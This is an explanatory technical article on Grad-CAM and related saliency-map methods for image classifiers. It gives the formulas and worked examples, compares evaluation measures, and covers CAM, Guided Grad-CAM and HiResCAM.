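# Grad-CAM and gradient-based saliency for image models: how the heatmaps are made, why they vary, and what can be adjusted

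## Image classifiers, gradients and heatmaps

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Given a trained classifier, a picture and one of the categories, it produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is an image-sized grid of numbers scoring how much each region mattered to the output. Software usually displays the grid in color over the picture, with red for the regions that mattered most. These heatmaps are common in medical imaging, where a radiologist may want to know whether a classifier that reports a tumor responded to the tumor or to something else in the scan. Grad-CAM dates from 2017 and belongs to a family of gradient-based methods, which build the heatmap from derivatives of the classifier's output.

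A heatmap shows only locations. If the bright area covers a dog's head, the viewer cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, offers this as one possible reason heatmaps helped people spot a model's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network, the type of classifier Grad-CAM was designed for, passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has many filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three by three. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative sums with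 zero, an operation called ReLU. The results for one filter (one "channel" of the layer) form a grid called a feature map. A layer with 512 channels outputs 512 feature maps, and each has high values, or activations, where its filter's pattern occurs in the image.

Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses the patterns by hand. Filters in the lower layers come to respond to edges and colors, and filters in the higher layers to objects and body parts, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) note in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The feature maps also shrink toward the top, because the network merges neighboring values. In GoogLeNet, one of the networks in that study, an image 224 pixels on its shorter side yields feature maps 56 cells across near the bottom, 14 further up and 7 at the top. The top maps have the richest content but the coarsest resolution, which is why Grad-CAM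 heatmaps look like soft blobs.

The last layers condense the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. A final operation, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes, so the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others. If a network with three classes gives boat a score of 4, aeroplane 2 and horse 0, the probability of boat is 0.87. If the aeroplane score falls to 0, the probability of boat rises to 0.96, although the boat score is unchanged. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used class scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images that a network would score highly for a given class. Their heatmaps also start from the class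 score.

Many newer classifiers use the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (a token), and passes the tokens through attention layers, where each token can use information from every other, however far apart their patches are. The class scores come from an extra "class token" that represents no patch but gathers information from all of them. Heatmap methods for transformers therefore have to use tokens or attention weights instead of convolutional feature maps.

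### Gradients and backpropagation

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes when another changes. If raising the blue value of a pixel by 0.01 raises the boat score by 0.02, the derivative of the score with respect to that value is about 2. The gradient is the list of such derivatives, one for every number in the image or one for every activation in a chosen layer.

Backpropagation computes all the derivatives of the class score in a single backward pass. Estimating the gradient by nudging each number in the image would mean running the network again for each one, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Backpropagation starts at the class score and works back one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the derivatives computed so far by the layer's local derivatives, which follow directly from the layer's arithmetic. Where a value feeds into several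 later ones, it adds up their contributions. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed, and the relevant derivatives are those with respect to the image or the feature maps.

The heatmap that Simonyan and colleagues proposed displays the gradient almost directly. Their reasoning begins with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it:

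S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b

where I is the image, b a constant and w the gradient of the class score at that image. For each pixel they took the largest absolute derivative among the three colors and plotted it. A bright pixel in such a map is one where a small change would move the score a lot. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass earlier, at a convolutional layer, and uses the averaged gradients as weights for adding up that layer's feature maps.

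### Tiny changes and large changes

Gradient-based methods measure how the class score would respond to a tiny change in the image, whereas perturbation methods make a large change and record the resulting output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gave an early example of perturbation, covering portions of an image and tracking the classifier's output. Two later methods, LIME and RISE, hide many random combinations of regions and work out from the outputs which regions mattered.

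Gradient-based and perturbation methods can disagree about the same region. If a score has leveled off, making a pixel slightly brighter will barely change it, but removing the whole object may lower it sharply. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, list this among the weaknesses of gradient-based methods, because a gradient measures local sensitivity, which need not match what a region contributed. Gradient-based methods are faster, since they usually need only one forward pass and one backward pass, while a perturbation method must run the classifier again for every altered image. But a perturbation method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on a model whose inner layers the user cannot access.

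### How to compare two heatmaps

Intersection over union (IoU) is one of several measures of how much heatmaps vary. It divides the area that two marked regions share by the total area they cover together. The result is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. To apply it to heatmaps, one first keeps only the highest-scoring pixels of each. If two maps each mark 100 pixels and have 50 in common, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, which may seem low given that half of each map's marked pixels are shared.

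Rank correlation orders all the pixels in each map by importance and measures how well the two orders match, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). A third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and reaches 1 for identical maps.

These measures can give opposite impressions of the same pair of maps. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares Grad-CAM maps from two ResNet-50 networks (a common convolutional design) with different training sets. The SSIM was about 0.85 to 0.87 with or without added smoothing, which suggests close agreement, but the IoU of the most important pixels was only 0.11 to 0.16. Grad-CAM maps consist of a few concentrated blocks, and this pattern keeps SSIM high even when the peaks fall in different places. A claim that Grad-CAM is "stable" or "unstable" is therefore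 hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### Localization and faithfulness

Other measures test a heatmap against something outside it, such as localization, the degree to which the heatmap falls on the object that a person has marked. Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, which considers only the heatmap's brightest point. The point is a hit if it lies on a marked object of the right class or within 15 pixels of one, and the score is the share of hits. Photographers tend to center their subjects, so the game can be easy. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, always pointing at the middle of the image scored 69.5 percent, against 79.3 percent for a plain gradient map from GoogLeNet. On the more crowded COCO photographs, pointing at the middle scored only 27.7 percent.

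A stricter test draws a box around the bright area and requires an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. This favors maps that cover the whole object, so it can reverse the pointing game's ranking. The variant of Zhang and colleagues' method that did best in the pointing game failed the box test on 57 percent of ImageNet images, against 39 percent for their simpler variant, because it usually highlighted only an object's most distinctive part.

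Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. The usual tests are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from the image in the heatmap's order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the class as they are removed. If the heatmap is faithful, the curve drops quickly and the area under it is small. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful heatmap should produce a large area.

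Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. For insertion, they preferred to start from a blurred image, because on a plain canvas the classifier might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon.

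*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the deletion method matters, using a vision transformer for breast MRI scans. Painting deleted patches black gave Grad-CAM an area under the curve of 0.347 and a random order 0.355, so the heatmap looked worthless. Dropping the patches from the transformer's attention computation gave Grad-CAM 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The model was weak, with an accuracy of 0.57 on a hard task, but only the deletion method differed between the two runs.

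A classifier that recognizes boats by the water illustrates the difference between faithfulness and localization. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs, a deep neural network and an older Fisher vector classifier, which uses statistics of small image patches. Both did well on boats, with average precisions of 77 percent for the network and 71 percent for the Fisher vector classifier. Their heatmaps, made by passing the score backward through each model, had little in common. The network relied on the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water at the bottom of the picture and labeled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane."

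A heatmap that highlights the water correctly shows what the Fisher vector classifier relies on to recognize boats, but it fails the pointing game because annotators drew their boxes around the boats. A heatmap that highlighted the hull would pass but mislead the user, who needs to know that the classifier relies on water before using it on images of boats on land. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a sailing boat on a trailer. Annotators can mark where an object is but not which evidence a model relies on, so *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats measures of localization and faithfulness as complementary and reports both.

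Localization and faithfulness also diverge in practice. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumor, with and without an extra training goal that rewards Grad-CAM maps for shifting with the image when it is flipped or cropped. With the extra goal, the pointing-game score rose from 27 to 36 percent. Insertion improved slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78, and deletion got slightly worse, from 0.36 to 0.41. Both of these changes are within the spread between test groups, so the maps moved toward the tumors without any clear gain in faithfulness. Earlier work had found that a classifier can predict the tumor type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumor, so a map that misses the tumor may still correctly show what the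 classifier used.

### Two complaints about gradient heatmaps

A common complaint is that gradient heatmaps vary too much. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* cites an experiment in which small, deliberately chosen changes to an image made the heatmap highlight very different pixels without changing the prediction. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained InceptionV3 networks.

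Some variation is correct, though. In the ship photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, their neural network responded to the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third, so good heatmaps of those photographs have to differ. Heatmaps also have to differ between a model that depends on hulls and one that depends on water. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that gives sharper pictures, did not, which suggests that they reveal little about what the network has learned.

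Variation in a heatmap is a fault when the evidence the model uses has not changed. This is hard to judge when a model is retrained. Two networks may differ only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the images and the starting weights, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) treats it as known that their heatmaps can differ too. If both networks depend on the same evidence, the difference is an error in the heatmap method. If one depends on the water around a boat and the other on the hull, the heatmaps reflect a real difference between the networks. Measuring how similar the heatmaps are cannot distinguish these cases, so one has to alter the images and see what each network responds to.

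The other complaint is that gradient-based methods give users less control, supposedly because they have fewer adjustable steps than perturbation methods. An adjustable step is a stage whose output the user can inspect and change before the next stage runs, whereas a setting is a number or option chosen in advance. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies both kinds of method. Its Grad-CAM computation turns gradients into channel weights, uses them to compute a weighted sum, and enlarges the resulting map, with no natural point for the user to intervene. Its LIME computation starts by dividing the image into regions, which the user can inspect and change.

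Several perturbation tools give users control over the image regions. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) lets them choose the model that divides the image and how fine the regions are, and *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets them correct the regions before the explanation runs. The comparison in *LIMEcraft* lists ordinary LIME as not allowing such corrections, so this kind of control depends on the tool even among perturbation methods.

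## How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap from any convolutional network without changing its layers or retraining it. A conference version followed in 2017 and a journal version in 2019. The method turns a class score into a heatmap using two short formulas and a resizing step, which determine what, if anything, a user can adjust.

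### From the class score to the channel weights

The user first chooses a class, usually the one the classifier ranked highest. Grad-CAM can also make a map for any other class, which helps when the model has confused two classes. The method works with any model output that has a derivative, not only class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures. When the question was the color of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

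The user also chooses the target layer, whose feature maps Grad-CAM combines. The default is the last convolutional layer. Late layers are better candidates than early ones because they respond to object parts and other patterns relevant to the class. But many older networks, including the VGG-16 network in several of these tests, end in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input and none corresponds to a place in the image. In these networks, the last convolutional layer is the latest one that still has a spatial grid. For the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues tried progressively earlier target layers in a 200-layer ResNet. The maps for a cat and a dog stayed on the right animal within the last group of layers, but not in earlier groups, whose grids have a different resolution. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly.

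Next, a forward pass of the image through the network produces the class score S_c and the feature maps of the target layer, which in VGG-16 are 512 grids of 14 by 14 activations. A backward pass then runs from the outputs to the target layer, with the starting gradient set to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. Like Simonyan and colleagues, Selvaraju and colleagues start from the score rather than the probability, which can rise merely because another class's score has fallen.

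The backward pass gives one derivative for every activation, 100,352 of them in VGG-16. Grad-CAM reduces these to one number per channel, the channel weight, by averaging over positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid, which is 196 for VGG-16. If every activation in channel k rose by the same tiny amount, the class score would change by that amount times Z times α_k. A positive weight therefore means that the channel responds to a pattern that raises the score on average, and a negative weight means that the pattern lowers it. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization of the network above the target layer. In other words, Grad-CAM treats the remaining layers as if they only multiplied each channel by a constant and added up the results.

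The Grad-CAM paper also tested taking the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average. This located objects slightly less well, perhaps because a maximum is more sensitive to noise. However, averaging discards where in the grid the gradient was large, which can put heat on regions that the model did not use.

### From the channel weights to the picture

The second formula combines the feature maps:

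H(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) )

At each position, Grad-CAM multiplies every channel's activation by the channel's weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The locations in the heatmap come from the feature maps, which are the same for every class. Only the weights depend on the class, so the heatmaps for a cat and a dog in one photograph combine the same 512 feature maps with different weights.

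A negative total means the patterns at that position lower the score on balance. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that such positions probably belong to other objects in the picture, so a map of the evidence for a class should leave them out. They checked this with the box test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent.

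A lower error in this test does not always mean a better map. Taking the absolute value of each gradient before averaging lowered the error to 58.19 percent, but the maps looked somewhat worse to the researchers, and they kept the signed gradients. Most ImageNet photographs show only one of the categories, so failing to distinguish between classes adds little to a map's error.

At this point, the heatmap is a 14-by-14 grid. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells. It then rescales the values, typically so that the largest becomes 1, and adds the colors.

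### A worked example

Suppose the target layer has only two channels, each with a 2-by-2 feature map:

```
A_1 =  4  0      A_2 =  0  0
       0  0             0  2
```

Suppose also that every gradient is 1 in the first channel and −0.5 in the second. The channel weights are the averages, so α_1 = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 and α_2 = −0.5. At the top left, the weighted sum is 1 × 4 + (−0.5) × 0 = 4. At the bottom right, it is 1 × 0 + (−0.5) × 2 = −1, and the other two positions have 0. ReLU removes the −1 and keeps the 4:

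```
weighted sum =  4   0      after ReLU =  4  0
                0  −1                    0  0
```

The finished map highlights the top left, where the first channel's pattern appears. The second channel was also active, but the map doesn't show this because that channel's pattern lowers the class score.

Enlarging this map to 4 by 4 pixels turns the top row from 4, 0 into 4, 3, 1, 0 under a common version of the interpolation rule. The 3 and the 1 come from the resizing alone, because the target layer has no values at that resolution. The soft edges of a real Grad-CAM map also come from resizing, so they don't show where the model's evidence ends.

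Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed reversing the sign of every gradient to find the regions that count against a class. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, the weighted sum has −4 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, and ReLU keeps only the 1. Removing what is at the bottom right should therefore make the model more confident in the class. After rescaling, this 1 is as bright as the 4 was in the first map, so colors can be compared only within a single heatmap.

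Grad-CAM can produce a clear heatmap for a class even when the model gives that class a very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog and a cat, after which VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer," the dog's class, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the boxer and the tiger cat still marked the right animals. The researchers count this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair if the purpose is to find the animals. But someone who saw only these two maps could not tell that the model had given both classes almost no probability.

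### CAM as a special case

Grad-CAM generalizes class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for networks of one particular design and presented at a conference in 2016. In these networks, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. A single linear layer then turns the means into class scores:

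S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A_k(i, j)

Here w_k is the trained weight that connects channel k to class c. A constant term would normally follow, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little difference to accuracy. The order of addition does not matter, so the same score is also

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ]

The bracket contains one number for each position. The grid of these numbers is the CAM heatmap, and their average is the class score. Computing the heatmap requires no gradients, because the weights can be read directly from the network.

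To see what Grad-CAM does on such a network, consider raising a single activation in channel k by a small amount. The channel's mean rises by 1/Z of that amount, and the class score changes by w_k/Z of it. The derivative is therefore

∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j) = w_k / Z

at every position in the grid. Averaging Z identical numbers changes nothing, so α_k = w_k/Z, and Grad-CAM's weighted sum is the CAM heatmap divided by Z. Rescaling for display removes the constant factor. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of a mean, in which case the weights are equal and no factor appears.) The only other difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

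The worked example fits a network of this design with w_1 = 4 and w_2 = −2. The means of the two feature maps are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The CAM heatmap has 16 at the top left and −4 at the bottom right. The values in Grad-CAM's weighted sum are a quarter of these, 4 and −1, and add up to the class score. ReLU then changes the −1 to 0, so the finished heatmap adds up to 4 instead of 3.

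GoogLeNet already ends in global average pooling, and Selvaraju and colleagues report the same error rates for CAM and Grad-CAM on it in the ImageNet box test, 60.09 percent when only the model's first guess counts and 49.34 percent when any of its first five may be right. The derivation also fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, who got nothing meaningful when they tried to make heatmaps from the size of the gradients alone at GoogLeNet's top layer. They attributed this to the gradients being independent of that layer's activations. If a channel's gradient is the same at every position, any variation across the image has to come from the feature map.

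For networks of other designs, CAM requires changing the architecture. Zhou and colleagues replaced VGG-16's fully connected layers with a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer followed by global average pooling, then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. It misclassified 33.4 percent of photographs, compared with 31.2 percent for the original. The same change raised the error rate of AlexNet, an older network, from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two more layers brought it back down to 44.9 percent. The resulting heatmap also explains the modified network, so it is of limited help in understanding the original.

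By removing some of GoogLeNet's upper layers, Zhou and colleagues raised the resolution of its last feature maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The error in the box test fell from 60.09 to 56.40 percent, although the network became worse at classification. Grad-CAM does not provide this gain in resolution because it uses the network's feature maps at their existing size.

In networks with global average pooling, CAM's weighted sum divides the class score exactly among the positions in the feature maps. Grad-CAM loses this exactness when applied to other architectures. In VGG-16, for example, three fully connected layers with ReLUs lie between the feature maps and the class score, so the gradients describe the network's behavior only near the given image, and the heatmap's values need not add up to the score.

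### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the score for "tiger cat" depends on the cat, but its cells are too coarse to show whether the stripes matter. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* introduced in 2014, gives much finer pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes it as a combination of two ways of passing signals back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. Deconvolution, an earlier technique from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ignores the forward input and blocks every signal that is itself negative. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in both cases, as these made-up values show:

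| Forward input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation zeroes the gradient at every unit that works against the chosen output, so the result is no longer a true gradient. The resulting picture has clean outlines of fur, ears and eyes, but it shows them for every animal in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost the same.

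Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to image size and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation picture. The product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, so the picture for "tiger cat" loses the dog but keeps the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Using deconvolution instead of guided backpropagation worked nearly as well but left more artifacts.

The researchers also tried the modified ReLU rules when computing Grad-CAM's channel weights. The guided rule reduced the error in the box test from 59.65 to 59.14 percent but made the maps worse at separating classes. The deconvolution rule raised the error to 83.95 percent, and the researchers concluded that negative gradients carry information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM therefore uses true gradients to choose the region and modified ones to draw the detail. The detail deserves less confidence than its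 sharpness suggests, because guided backpropagation later failed tests that replaced a network's trained weights with random ones.

### Tests of localization

Most of the evaluation that Selvaraju and colleagues carried out between 2016 and 2019 concerns where the heatmaps fall or what people can read from them. Their main numerical test was the ImageNet localization task. They kept the pixels above 15 percent of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. An answer is correct only if the network names the right class and the box overlaps the annotated one sufficiently. For top-1 error, only the network's first guess counts, and for top-5 error, any of its first five guesses may be right. The VGG-16 results, in percent, were as follows:

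| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, on the modified network | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Plain backpropagation | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

The last method is the variant by Zhang and colleagues that performed best in their pointing game. Plain backpropagation refers to the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, who used a segmentation program called GrabCut to turn the scattered bright pixels into an object outline. Grad-CAM did almost five points better than these maps without such a step.

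Grad-CAM had a lower top-1 localization error than CAM because it left the classifier unchanged, while CAM's modified network misclassified more photographs. A misclassified photograph counts as a localization error however good the box is. Among the photographs each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM drew an acceptable box for about 62 percent and CAM for about 64 percent, so their heatmaps were about equally good at covering objects. CAM had the lower top-5 localization error.

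Selvaraju and colleagues also used the pointing game, but they made heatmaps for the network's five highest-ranked classes rather than only for objects in the photograph. Some of those classes are usually absent from the picture, so a method could reject a class if its heatmap's maximum was below a threshold, and a correct rejection counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet trained on COCO photographs, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent and contrastive excitation backprop scored 60.30 percent.

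The change of rules probably decided the result. Under the original rules, Zhang and colleagues had measured 53.8 percent for their contrastive method on COCO with GoogLeNet and 41.6 percent for CAM, whose brightest point on that network should be the same as Grad-CAM's. The new version also rewards faint heatmaps when the object is absent. That is useful for finding objects but questionable as a test of explanations, because a network that ranks an absent object among its top five has responded to something in the picture, and a faithful heatmap should show what that was.

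Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps as rough starting points for training a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. Replacing CAM maps with Grad-CAM maps raised the intersection over union on PASCAL VOC 2012 from 44.6 to 49.6 percent. Like the box test and the pointing game, this test measures agreement with human annotation, so it evaluates localization, not faithfulness.

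### Human studies

Two studies tested what workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could tell from the pictures. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, so they provide little evidence about the coarse maps on their own.

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether viewers could tell which class a visualization was meant to explain. They took PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made a visualization for one of them, and asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" They tested four methods on 90 image-category pairs and collected nine answers per visualization from 43 workers. The workers were right 44.44 percent of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing, and 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying deconvolution by Grad-CAM in the same way raised the workers' accuracy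 from 53.33 to 60.37 percent.

In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could judge the networks only by their explanations. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

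Workers therefore favored the better model with either method, and Grad-CAM contributed the difference of 0.27. The study does not show why they favored it. VGG-16's pictures may have shown better evidence or just looked tidier. Neither experiment tests faithfulness, because the workers could not check the pictures against what the networks did when the evidence changed.

### Comparison with occlusion maps

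The one numerical test of faithfulness compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps, which record how far the class score falls as a small patch hides each part of the image in turn. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows why occlusion is informative, using a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The network answered "pomeranian" for most positions of a gray square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view.

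Selvaraju and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each method's heatmaps and the occlusion maps, averaged over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than the earlier methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but a correlation of 0.254 is low, so the Grad-CAM maps miss most of what the occlusion maps record about the relative importance of regions. The comparison with CAM is also complicated because CAM needs a modified network on architectures such as VGG-16, and the modified network may depend on different parts of the image.

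The occlusion maps may account for part of the disagreement. If a network can recognize a cat by either ear, hiding one ear at a time will hardly change the score, and both ears will look unimportant. The maps also depend on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels for their illustrations and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Still, an occlusion map records how the model's output changes when part of the image is hidden, which none of the other tests measured.

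They also described a case in which heatmaps led to a testable prediction about a model. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a popular search engine. The model did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a separate test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model was judging by gender, and it did misclassify several female doctors and male nurses. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women.

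The researchers then added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 90 percent on the test set, which was more evenly balanced between men and women. In the examples they show, the new model's heatmaps fell on white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The original model's heatmaps had pointed to a cue and its errors followed that cue, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a well-placed box. But this is a single case, and balancing such a lopsided training set would probably have improved accuracy whatever the heatmaps had shown.

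## When the heatmap marks regions the model did not use

The doctor-and-nurse heatmaps highlighted a cue that the model used, but Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that the model did not use. It loses information when it averages the gradients, drops negative values and enlarges the grid. Averaging causes the most serious loss, because it can make the heatmap brightest at a place that has no effect on the class score.

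### How averaging moves the peak

Suppose the target layer has one channel with a 2-by-2 feature map, and the rest of the network multiplies the top-right activation by 4 to get the class score:

```
feature map =  4  2      gradients =  0  4
               0  0                   0  0
```

The score is 4 × 2 = 8. The other three activations have no influence on it, so their gradients are 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, (0 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and multiplies the whole feature map by the result. The alternative is to multiply each activation by its own gradient:

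```
Grad-CAM =  4  2      cell by cell =  0  8
            0  0                      0  0
```

The Grad-CAM map peaks at the top left, but replacing the 4 there with 0 or 100 would leave the score at 8. The score comes from the top right, where the cell-by-cell product is 8, compared with 0 at the top left. A user would wrongly conclude from the map that the model relied mainly on the top left.

Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. A single channel weight can brighten or dim a feature map, or reverse its sign, but it cannot change the pattern within the map. Grad-CAM therefore cannot show when later layers use one part of a feature map and ignore another. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes the same fault as a violation of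 the dummy axiom, a rule from game theory that gives no credit to a player who never changes the outcome. Grad-CAM violates this rule by giving the most credit to the top-left cell, which never changes the model's output.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin turned the cell-by-cell product into a method, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping):

H(i, j) = Σ_k ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j)

A ReLU then removes negative totals for display, as in Grad-CAM. The method uses the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM and omits only the averaging. Its grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's, despite the name.

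HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The class score of such a network is

S_c = b + Σ_k Σ_i Σ_j w_k(i, j) A_k(i, j)

where b is a constant and every position in every channel has its own trained weight. The gradient of the score at a position is that weight, so HiResCAM's products are the very terms that the network adds up. Before the ReLU, the heatmap's values plus b equal the class score, and a position is positive only if its activations raise the score on balance.

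The guarantee does not hold if the target layer is an earlier layer, or if the network has several fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

They compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the average pooling. For each class they measured the mean distance between the heatmap and the true contributions of the positions. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 by definition, because the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's distance on the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, so the gradients of a trained network vary enough across positions to change the map.

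Grad-CAM's maps were usually larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. Crowd workers compared the two for 250 image-class pairs. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger 71 percent of the time and the HiResCAM map bigger 14 percent of the time. For potted plants, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger only 22 percent of the time and the HiResCAM map bigger 68 percent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, with a mean intersection over union of 31.8 percent against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant. That overlap is useful for outlining objects, but a map that covers the whole dog is a misleading explanation if the network used only the head.

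In the same paper, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. Both maps came from the same model and the same scan. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a model that was using the right region.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

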